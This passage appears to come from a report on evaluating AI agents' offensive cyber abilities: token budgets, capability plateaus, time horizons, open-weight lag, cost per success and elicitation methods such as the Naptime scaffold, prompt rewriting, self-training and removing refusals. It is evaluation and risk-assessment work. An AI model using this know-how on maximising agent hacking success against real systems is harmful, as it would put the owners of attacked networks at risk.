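Results on cyber ranges should depend more on the token budget than results on CTF tasks, because ranges take longer. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on "The Last Ones" and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on "The Last Ones" rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

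A 59% gain on 9.8 steps gives about 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for Opus 4.6 with 100 million tokens. The tenfold increase in budget therefore added about six steps, compared with about eight from 18 months of new models. AISI notes that operators need no particular technical skill to get the gain from a larger budget. On the industrial range, however, even the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

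AISI reported no plateau in this study, but McFadyen and colleagues examined five models separately on "The Last Ones" and found that two, Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, had levelled off. GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving at 100 million tokens. With five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in one run between 50 million and 100 million tokens would add 0.6 points and put g at about 2. A level curve on this range therefore means that no run gained a step between those two budgets.

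The curve for Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, flattened at a low level. McFadyen and colleagues think the model had reached the limit of its ability, in which case more tokens only produced more failed attempts at the same obstacle. The curve for Mythos Preview, the newest model, flattened near the top. A run that has completed all 32 steps cannot score any higher, and according to AISI this version of the model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. Its average was still below the maximum, so some runs stalled, and only those could have improved.

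An earlier version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and AISI found that it was still improving at 100 million tokens. The newer version was stronger but had a flatter curve at the cap, so treating a flat curve as a sign of weakness would have ranked the two in the wrong order. The meaning of a flat curve depends on the score. Close to 100%, it mostly reflects the benchmark's ceiling, but at 30% it doesn't show why the model stopped improving.

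### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model's curve can lie above an older one's because the newer model has greater reach, reliability or efficiency, which McFadyen and colleagues separate task by task. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, a threshold that excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is the share of its runs on those tasks that succeed. Efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to solve them.

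Reach, reliability and token efficiency all improved on the CTF tasks. In a regression, the newest model's chance of having a task of average difficulty within reach was about 49 percentage points higher than the oldest model's. Reliability rose by about 22 points, and both gains were larger on harder tasks. The newest model also needed about a quarter as many output tokens per solved task as the oldest, but this compares somewhat different sets of tasks because newer models solve more of them. On the 27 tasks within reach of all ten models, the newest needed about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

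Greater efficiency shifts the curve of score against token budget to the left, so the model gets the same score with fewer tokens, though its score at a very large budget may not change. Greater reach raises the right-hand end of the curve, often only at budgets larger than a small test allows. Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor in a test with a low token cap. It may be able to solve harder tasks, or it may merely finish the same tasks before reaching the cap. The difference hardly matters for a relative claim at that budget. But at least for an actor who could have paid for more tokens, the ceiling has risen only if the new model can do something its predecessor couldn't do with a larger budget.

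Progress is also uneven across tasks. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A higher average score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will do at least as well on every task, and an older model may still be the better choice for a particular attack.

### Where extra compute helps less

McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models on five benchmarks outside security. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If so, hacking is close to the best case for extra compute, and other dangerous abilities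 shouldn't be assumed to improve as steeply without testing.

Raw gains can mislead when the budgets grow by different factors. On TerminalBench, which has agents carry out technical work at a command line, the score rose by only 1.3 points when the budget went from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. That increase is less than half a doubling, and at that rate a tenfold increase would add about nine points, so the score was still rising fairly steeply. SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, gained 0.3 points when the budget nearly doubled. That is about one point per tenfold increase, so its score was almost flat.

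A larger budget may improve performance less on defensive security work than on offensive work. Kassianik and colleagues had agents search security logs to answer questions about recorded intrusions. When they doubled DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20, its score went from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. An agent that has missed the relevant evidence often keeps searching in the wrong place.

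*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) compares ten models on ten CTF challenges. Average use ranged from 8.8 million to 58.1 million tokens per run, and the models that used more tokens did not reliably do better. This is consistent with the capability curves, which compare one model with itself at different budgets. When different models are compared, high token use may only mean that a weak agent kept going long before it failed.

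The cyber curves also depend on two features of AISI's set-up. All the runs used a simple ReAct-style scaffold, so McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound. A better scaffold could raise a curve that has gone flat, so even a plateau reflects both the model and the scaffold. AISI also told the agents whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and only 9.3 without it. On TerminalBench, which is more like hacking, feedback made no significant difference to eventual success. Nobody has published the same comparison for AISI's cyber tasks. The feedback is realistic for many attacks, since an intruder can see whether an attempt to gain access has worked, but it is less realistic when the agent can't tell a real secret from a decoy.

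Finally, the curves describe a single long run, but the same token budget could be split into several shorter runs that each start afresh. On TerminalBench, McFadyen and colleagues compared one run of 10 million tokens with ten runs of 1 million each. The single run succeeded 65.7% of the time, and at least one of the ten short runs succeeded 72.0% of the time. Below a total of about 5 million tokens, the single run did better because the short runs were too short to make progress. Splitting helped newer models less, and it made Opus 4.6's results slightly worse. They did not run this analysis on the cyber tasks, so it is unclear whether an attacker with 100 million tokens should use them all in one attempt.

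### Extending the curve beyond the tested budget

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It illustrates the consequences with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, which makes log2(25), or about 4.64, doublings. The gain is therefore

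(30 − 5) / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 percentage points per doubling

Linear interpolation between the two results gives the model a score of about 17.5% at 10 million tokens. If a laboratory had set a risk threshold at 20%, the same model would fall below it when tested at 10 million tokens and well above it when tested at 50 million.

The line through the two scores cannot hold at every budget. It gives about 35% at 100 million tokens, 53% at a billion and 100% at around 410 billion, and it reaches zero at just over a million tokens, below which it gives impossible negative scores. It has to bend somewhere at both ends, and two scores cannot show where. A model that reached 30% at 10 million tokens and then stopped improving would produce the same two scores as a model that was still improving at 50 million. At 100 million tokens, the stalled model would still score 30%, about five points below the line's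 forecast. A score at 25 million tokens would have distinguished the two models.

Extending even a long, straight, well-measured curve is risky. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain the straight line by looking at individual tasks. As the budget grows, the chance of success on a single task follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero, climbing over a fairly narrow range of budgets and then levelling off. The climb happens at different budgets for different tasks, so the average of many such curves can look like a straight line.

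They find that this climb within one long run spans a narrower range of budgets than independent retries would produce. If each attempt has a small fixed chance of success, raising the overall chance from 10% to 90% by retrying takes about 22 times the budget. The range is presumably narrower within one run because the agent builds on earlier work instead of starting again.

If this explanation is right, the slope beyond the cap depends on how many unsolved tasks have success rates that climb at budgets just above it, which is partly a property of the benchmark. The same model's score would keep rising on a suite with many ten-hour tasks at budgets where its score on a suite of one-hour tasks had gone flat. AISI's narrow suite has no task longer than 12 hours, so its curve has to level off eventually, but the model's real-world capability may stop improving at a different budget.

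Jorgensen and colleagues also find that it is hard to predict from older models' results which new tasks a new model will solve. However, they could tell successive generations apart by fitting their statistical model to just 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens. Those runs use at most 20 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation, with five runs on each of 107 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per run, could use almost 27 billion. Short runs may therefore be enough to show which model is stronger, but evaluators still need long runs to find out how far a model gets with 50 million tokens.

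Some evidence suggests that the benefits of very long runs fade. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proves that independent retries raise performance, measured as a chess-style Elo rating, linearly with the logarithm of compute. In its experiments, agents improved no faster than this after the scaffold had condensed their record a few times, though expert humans in the same kind of programming contest did. The result may not carry over to hacking, because the contests reward steadily better solutions, whereas a CTF task has one right answer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, describes a plateau in every period of model releases it examined, but also finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time. That would fit AISI's experience, in which models from before November 2025 tended to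 level off early. Newer models may level off at budgets larger than AISI has tried.

If a model's score is still rising when the token budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on its absolute capability, and a somewhat larger budget would probably raise it. Nobody has measured how far it would rise at larger budgets, which many attackers could afford. At the price AISI gave for Opus 4.6, a run of a billion tokens would cost about $850. AISI cites a software test by the research group Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

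## Comparing models at equal budgets

Evaluators who want to follow progress over several years sometimes choose a small budget, even though it hides part of what a model can do. In its series of cyber time horizons, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which lets it compare models released more than a year apart. AISI acknowledges that this limit understates what the strongest models can do.

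### How to fit a time horizon

A time horizon condenses a model's results on many tasks into a single length of time. METR developed the method for software tasks, and *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* sets out the steps for hacking. The evaluator gives each task a length in expert time, runs the model on all of them and fits an S-shaped curve to the way success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

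p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model solves a task of length t, h is the length at which that chance is 50%, and k sets how sharply success falls with length. The fit finds the h and k that best match the recorded successes and failures. The horizon at 80% success is then

h80 = h × (1/4)^(1/k)

Suppose a model's 50% horizon, h, is two hours and the slope, k, is 1. The model should solve 67% of one-hour tasks and 14% of 12-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With the same h and a k of 0.5, the 80% horizon is 7.5 minutes. A 50% horizon therefore can't replace an 80% horizon, which AISI uses in its main series.

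AISI then plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later had horizons well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump.

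### Why the cap is so low

The cap makes results comparable. It is also needed because, without it, success rates become so high that AISI finds the horizons impossible to calculate.

Estimating h requires failures on long tasks, and the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. If a model solves every task, a curve with h at 100 hours and k at 2 fits well, since it predicts 98.6% success at 12 hours. A curve with h at 1,000 hours fits even better, and the fit keeps improving as h increases.

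The cap brings failures back by making the tasks harder, but the newest models in the series are still close to the limit of what the suite can measure. With 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The upper error bars on their horizons are therefore very wide. AISI could lower the cap again, but the horizon would then depend more on how few tokens a model needs and less on what it can eventually do.

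### What comparability costs

In July 2026 AISI recalculated the horizons with 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the earlier budget. The larger budget raised the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14, a sevenfold increase, or about 2.8 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, new models would take about 13 months to produce the same increase at a fixed budget.

The horizon has clearly grown a lot, but the 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one because it is extrapolated beyond the longest task in the suite. AISI obtained it with a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values of the curve's parameters. The penalty makes it possible to get an estimate even when a model hardly ever fails, but the estimate then depends partly on how strong the penalty is.

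Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found an effect of similar size in a separate study of 291 tasks, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Each doubling of the budget multiplied the horizon by about 1.7, compared with about 1.6 in AISI's figures.

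The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the year before its July study, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, so the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a somewhat different period.

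The trend is steeper at the larger budget because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A low cap therefore lowers their scores more than older models' scores, which makes recent progress look slower. AISI's low-budget series still supports the claim that newer models are stronger at 2.5 million tokens, but it can't be used to estimate the rate of progress for an attacker who uses more tokens.

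McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets across a wide range, because high budgets bear on what a well-resourced actor could do and low budgets on what almost anyone could do.

### Can a cap reverse a ranking?

The cap can change the order of the models as well as the size of the differences between them. For example, suppose hypothetical model A scores 20% at 2.5 million tokens and gains two points with each doubling of the budget, while hypothetical model B scores 12% at the same starting budget and gains five points per doubling.

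| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 10 million | 24.0% | 22.0% |
| 20 million | 26.0% | 27.0% |
| 50 million | 28.6% | 33.6% |

Model A starts eight points ahead and loses three points of its lead with each doubling. The curves cross after 8/3 doublings, at

2.5 million × 2^(8/3) ≈ 16 million tokens

An evaluator with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and one with a cap of 50 million would publish opposite rankings, and both rankings would be correct for their budgets. A claim that one model is stronger than another is therefore incomplete unless it states the token budget.

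The best evidence that changes in rank are uncommon as token budgets grow comes from AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models. AISI matched each open-weight model to the closed model it most resembled, and the matches stayed the same at 50 million tokens. But this check could easily have missed a change in rank, because two models with close scores can change places without altering the matches. The matched models also came out only four or five months apart, so they probably gain from extra tokens at similar rates. Changes in rank are more likely between models that gain at very different rates.

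The same study shows something close to a crossing on "The Last Ones". According to AISI, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model in the comparison, but it later stalled and ended well behind Opus 4.6. If AISI had stopped the runs at around step 7, GLM-5.2 would have looked at least as good as models that went much further. The early lead was small, though, and each average is based on about ten runs.

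When Kassianik and colleagues counted only Cybench successes that cost up to $0.80, DeepSeek V4 Flash led Opus 4.8 by 20.5 points. Raising the limit to $2.10 reduced the lead to 11.9 points.

Models can rank in a surprising order for reasons other than a cap. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, OpenAI's lightweight o4-mini slightly outperformed larger flagship models, including OpenAI's o3. Chance may explain this result, since Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, lists single-shot testing among that work's limitations.

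### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's open-weight study measures the gap between open and closed models in months. For each open model, AISI found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their release dates. It estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lag was longer on cyber ranges than on narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty, which puts it four months behind. On the ranges it matched Opus 4.5, which puts it almost seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on narrow tasks. On "The Last Ones" it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model on cyber tasks even when new. V4-Pro's lag on that range was therefore more than seven months, which is outside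 the headline estimate.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* offers an explanation for the difference. The gap between open and closed models seems to lie less in basic security knowledge than in how reliably and efficiently a model sustains a long operation, which short tasks hardly test.

Lags in months are also less precise than they look. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so matching GLM-5.2 to one instead of the other changes the estimated lag by about three months. A fairly small difference in performance could account for the gap between "four months" and "seven".

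Other estimates are similar. Lyptus put the lag at about 5.7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes its estimate for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, using an index that combines several benchmarks.

All these estimates show how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. There is now some evidence that they can. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to do so. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and their finding concerns a similar kind of ability rather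 than an equal score.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecasts that open models will probably match the Astra models' cyber capabilities during 2027. Haigh based this on a lag of four to six months, Help Net Security reports. The forecast is a reasonable basis for planning only if the next jump in capability reaches open models as quickly as the last one did.

### Equal tokens, equal dollars or equal time

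Tokens are convenient for tracking progress because they are easy to count and don't change with prices, but they are a poor measure of what an attacker spends. AISI gave the price of a 100-million-token run as $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, one run with Opus 4.6 costs as much as about 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Cost depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token, and one model may need more tokens than another for the same job. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a ratio of about 45. This is smaller than the 71-fold difference in the price of a full run, presumably because V4-Pro used more tokens. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

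Seventy-one attempts can turn a negligible success rate into a serious one. If a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^71 ≈ 51%

With equal token budgets, this cheap model looks far weaker than an expensive one that succeeds half the time, but with equal dollar budgets the two are about level. A standard test would also probably miss the cheap model's ability, because ten attempts at a 1% success rate all fail about 90% of the time. To guard against this kind of error, optstop, AISI's tool for ending evaluations early, requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

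The 51% figure depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. An attacker usually has a particular target, and the 1% may be an average over targets with very different success rates. In each row below, the average success rate per attempt is 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 71 attempts at a randomly chosen target varies widely.

| How the 1% arises | Chance of at least one success in 71 attempts |
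|---|---|
| 1% on every target | 51% |
| 2% on half the targets, 0% on the rest | 38% |
| 10% on a tenth of the targets, 0% on the rest | 10% |
| 100% on one target in a hundred, 0% on the rest | 1% |

The lower rows describe a model that repeats the same mistake. If it never tries a step that the target requires, all 71 attempts fail for the same reason. Defenders may also react to a failed attempt, which lowers the chances of every later one. An attacker who can choose among many targets is better off, because in every row, spreading 71 attempts over 71 randomly chosen targets gives about a 51% chance of at least one success.

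Evaluators who fix a budget in tokens or dollars must still decide how to divide it among runs. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget into ten short runs raised the average score on TerminalBench but helped newer models less, and they found the same pattern on their four other benchmarks outside security. On a 12-problem sample of FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Allowing only one long run may therefore handicap older models slightly, even though every model gets the same number of tokens.

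Models can also be compared at equal time. The two models in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) tied on success rate, but GPT-6 Astra's median time was 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 15.4. With a 24-hour limit, at least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would still have succeeded, but at most five of GPT-6 Astra's 11. The limit would have separated the two models, as AISI's token cap separates models on its narrow tasks.

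Time matters most to an attacker who needs to finish before somebody notices or repairs the weakness. It also limits the value of cheap retries, because 71 long runs in sequence could take months, and 71 simultaneous runs against a single network would be hard to overlook. But running time depends on the hosting service's speed as well as the model, so a ranking by time may change when the provider adds hardware.

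### The expected cost of a success

Irregular proposes a measure that combines price, retries and success rate. The expected cost per success is the total cost of all runs, including the failures, divided by the number of successes. If an average run costs c and succeeds with probability p, it is

expected cost per success = c / p

Irregular gives two examples from tests of a leading model.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
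|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Even at a success rate of 1.7%, a success costs $224 on average, which many criminals could afford. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such a challenge as practically solved. That goes a little far, because an attacker who spent exactly $224 would have about a 63% chance of success. A 95% chance would take about 175 runs, or $667. Both calculations assume independent attempts.

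The estimates can also be very imprecise when successes are rare. The 4.16% rate could have come from one success in 24 runs. If it did, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost per success could range from about $190 to $38,000.

In the second challenge, a successful run cost $7.15 on average, while the average over all runs was $40.18. Most of the money went on runs that never succeeded. The evaluator could have reduced the cost per success by stopping runs earlier, as long as the successful runs had already finished.

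In their joint work on larger budgets, AISI and Irregular examined this trade-off by calculating the cost per success at different limits. They expected a U-shaped curve, with the cost high at very small budgets because hardly any runs succeed, falling as more runs have time to finish, and rising again when extra tokens mainly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Their results on difficult challenges followed this pattern.

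Suppose a million tokens cost $1 and an evaluator makes 100 runs. One run succeeds after 4 million tokens, 14 after 8 million, 5 after 16 million and 2 after 40 million. The other 78 never succeed.

| Cap per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 1 | $499 | $499 |
| 10 million | 15 | $966 | $64 |
| 20 million | 20 | $1,796 | $90 |
| 50 million | 22 | $4,176 | $190 |

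Of these four caps, 10 million tokens gives the cheapest successes. Raising the cap to 20 million adds five successes for another $830, or $166 each, which is more than the earlier ones cost on average. AISI suggests using the low point of the curve to avoid overspending on evaluations. The low point is also sensible for comparing models on price, because each model can have the cap that suits it best. It is too low for estimating the model's ceiling, since the success rate in this example rises from 15% at 10 million tokens to 22% at 50 million. An attacker with one valuable target might be willing to pay $190 for a success that the cheaper runs would miss.

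The measure fits attackers who can try many systems, retry freely and accept frequent failure. Irregular excludes cases in which a skilled group attacks one particular system and can't risk detection. In those cases, the chance of success in the first few attempts matters more than the cost. The measure is also undefined when a model never succeeds. Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up, since failure after spending $10,000 is very different from failure after spending $2.

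Some cost figures now come from real software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Such figures go out of date quickly. Irregular notes that a challenge costing $500 today might cost $50 a year later, and recommends publishing token counts beside the dollar amounts so readers can apply current prices.

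## How elicitation effort changes results

A larger budget lets an agent work for longer in the same way. Attackers can also change how it works, with better instructions, better tools or more training, and an evaluator who wants to know how far they could get has to try similar changes. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and what better elicitation would have shown:

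gap = (the maximum of S(m, T, B, E, O) over every E the actor could supply) − S(m, T, B, E₀, O)

Here E₀ is the elicitation used in the original test, and the model, tasks, budget and operator stay the same. Nobody can try every E, so experiments compare a few set-ups, and the best result gives a lower bound on the gap. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

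### Revealing an ability or adding one

Some changes reveal an ability that the model already has, while others supply it from outside.

| Change | Example | Does it reveal ability or add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Stating the goal clearly, or asking for a plan first | Reveals it, unless the prompt hints at the solution |
| Tools | A debugger, or a way to run code | A general tool reveals it; a tool that carries out the attack adds it |
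| Scaffold | Steps for planning and checking work | Usually reveals it; disputed when the steps contain expert knowledge |
| Context management | Keeping the useful parts of a long record | Reveals it |
| Selection among attempts | Making ten attempts and keeping the best | Reveals it if the target shows which attempt worked; otherwise the person or program choosing adds judgement |
| Further training | Training on records of successful attacks | Disputed: a little training may only change habits, but new material can teach new skills |
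| Human help | An expert who redirects a stuck agent | Adds the expert's ability, though a small nudge may only reveal the model's |
| Removing refusals | Testing a version without safety training | Reveals it |

METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines distinguish spurious failures from real ones. A failure is spurious if a bug fix, a little training or some work on the scaffold would correct it, and the same change would work on almost any other task. Typical examples are badly formatted answers and refusals, which caused all of GPT-5.5's failures on Cybench. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a change that helps on one task may hurt on another. For instance, an agent that checks every step avoids mistakes but may run out of tokens. METR based these categories on experience and had not tested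 whether failures divide this way.

The distinction doesn't affect a ceiling claim about a named actor, because that ceiling includes anything the actor could supply. It matters to a laboratory deciding whether its own model is the source of a danger, because withholding one model achieves little if a tool works equally well with any model.

### How a prompt hid the stronger models

One of the clearest examples is from 2024. In April, *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024) presented Meta's suite of security tests, on which no model did well at exploiting software flaws. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, reran two of the tests with a scaffold called Naptime.

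Meta's version showed the model a whole program and asked for a single answer, in a format that left no room for reasoning. Naptime gave the model up to 16 steps and tools to browse the code, run short scripts and watch the program in a debugger. On the first test, which involves a common type of memory flaw, the scores (out of 1) were:

| Model | Original prompt, best of 20 attempts | Naptime, best of 20 attempts |
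|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 |

With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo looked about as good as GPT-4 Turbo and far better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but with Naptime it came last. The original test used the same conditions for all four models, but it hid most of the difference between strong and weak ones. Every success with the original prompt was a partial solution worth half marks, so further attempts would have raised the scores to only about 0.50. The GPT models found more of these partial solutions mainly because their answers varied more.

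Even the Naptime scores depended on the prompt's wording. Like Meta's prompt, Naptime's did not mention that the model had to find and exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve too, so the order of the two weakest models is uncertain.

The second test shows how easy it is to overestimate an elicitation gap. The best score rose from 0.24 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with Naptime, but Glazunov and Brand had also added software that detects crashes more reliably. That alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32, with no change to the agent. They then found that some tasks had an unintended easy solution. With that solution removed and the crash detector used for both set-ups, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 in 20 attempts with the plain prompt and 0.55 with Naptime.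 This gap of 23 points is less than half the 52-point rise from 0.24 to 0.76.

### How a simple agent solved 95% of a benchmark

Later in 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* by Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues described similar work at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. They used InterCode CTF, a set of puzzles from a hacking competition for high school students. Earlier studies had reported success rates of 29%, 40% and 72%, while Palisade's best agent solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%). However, the earlier studies used different models and left out different tasks, so elicitation doesn't explain the whole rise.

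Palisade's baseline is a fairer comparison. In a set-up close to the benchmark's original one, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks within ten attempts. The final agent also used GPT-4o, with the newer o1-preview for one planning step, and solved 81 within five attempts. Palisade had given the model its full record instead of only the last five steps, installed tools that it had tried to use, allowed more turns and asked it to reason before each action.

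Turtayev and colleagues then undid some of these changes one at a time. The agent solved eight fewer tasks with the original method of reading the model's commands and four fewer with a 10-turn limit. Removing the extra software or the planning step each reduced the total by three. These losses are small beside the total gain of 38 tasks, perhaps because five attempts can make up for one missing part. The largest loss came from how commands were formatted and read, which has little to do with hacking skill. It was only two tasks smaller than the ten-task loss from replacing GPT-4o with the much weaker GPT-4o mini.

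The 95% may overstate how well the agent would do on new puzzles. The team improved the agent over several weeks while watching it fail on these same tasks, and they report no held-out test tasks. The model might also have seen the answers in training. When the team asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right. Seven took only a turn or two, which the team attributed to the tasks being easy, but they still suspected that part of the benchmark was in the training data.

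### What $36 of tuning can add

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) divided the same benchmark into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks. Its hypothetical attacker rents an H100 GPU for eight hours, for a total of less than $36, gets no outside help, and learns only whether each attempt worked. The attacker's model, the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds.

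Wei and colleagues compared five ways to spend the eight hours:

- They made repeated attempts at each task.
- They allowed more rounds within an attempt, although the agent often got stuck repeating one command.
- After each failure, they had the model read the record of the failed attempt and rewrite its own task prompt.
- They trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs from the development tasks.
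- They had the model redesign its scaffold, keeping the designs that did best on the development tasks.

Rewriting the prompt worked best, raising the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, which would put it above 81%. Part of that gain comes from extra attempts, because the baseline agent had one and the improved agent had several. But rewriting also beat the same number of plain retries, so pass@k from plain retries understates the most an attacker could get from repeated attempts.

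After five passes of self-training on the 33 runs, the model did better on the test tasks at every number of attempts. After ten passes, it did better on single attempts at the development tasks, but its solutions became less varied and its success rate over many attempts fell. The more heavily trained model could therefore be better for an attacker with one chance but worse for an attacker with ten. It is debatable whether this training added ability, since the model had produced all the examples itself, but they helped it solve tasks it hadn't seen.

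Most of the gains that take little computing also require a target the attacker can reset, such as a program on the attacker's own computer. Against a live system, the attacker has to improve the agent in advance on practice tasks, which takes more computing. Wei and colleagues recommend separate risk assessments for the two cases.

They mainly criticized earlier evaluators for stopping too soon. None of the seven earlier evaluations they reviewed tried prompt rewriting, self-training or scaffold redesign. They ask evaluators at least to keep adding attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and to show that it has. Their own result is also a lower bound, because they gave the attacker no web access, no expert advice and little computing power.

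### Do newer models need less help?

All these experiments used older models. The elicitation gap may have shrunk if newer models do nearly as well with a plain scaffold as with a more elaborate one.

Some evidence from software tasks suggests that the choice of scaffold matters less for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, found that published scores for GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. The range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was only 73.2% to 77.6%, even though it covers two models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own simple scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products. Neither product gave a longer time horizon for the models tested, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

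Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found that the same model's success differed by only 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. But some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. A wasteful scaffold could therefore make a capable model look weak under a low token cap.

Evaluators can't assume that a plain scaffold is good enough just because the model is new. On *EverydayBench* (2026), a set of office-style digital tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of tasks with OpenAI's own scaffold and 13.0% with the Qwen Code scaffold.

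### When the tool does the work

The most informative comparison for hacking itself is between models with and without a specialized toolkit. In 2025, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. The models' best result with ordinary tools was a single stolen file. With Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's general instructions into specific commands, they fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more.

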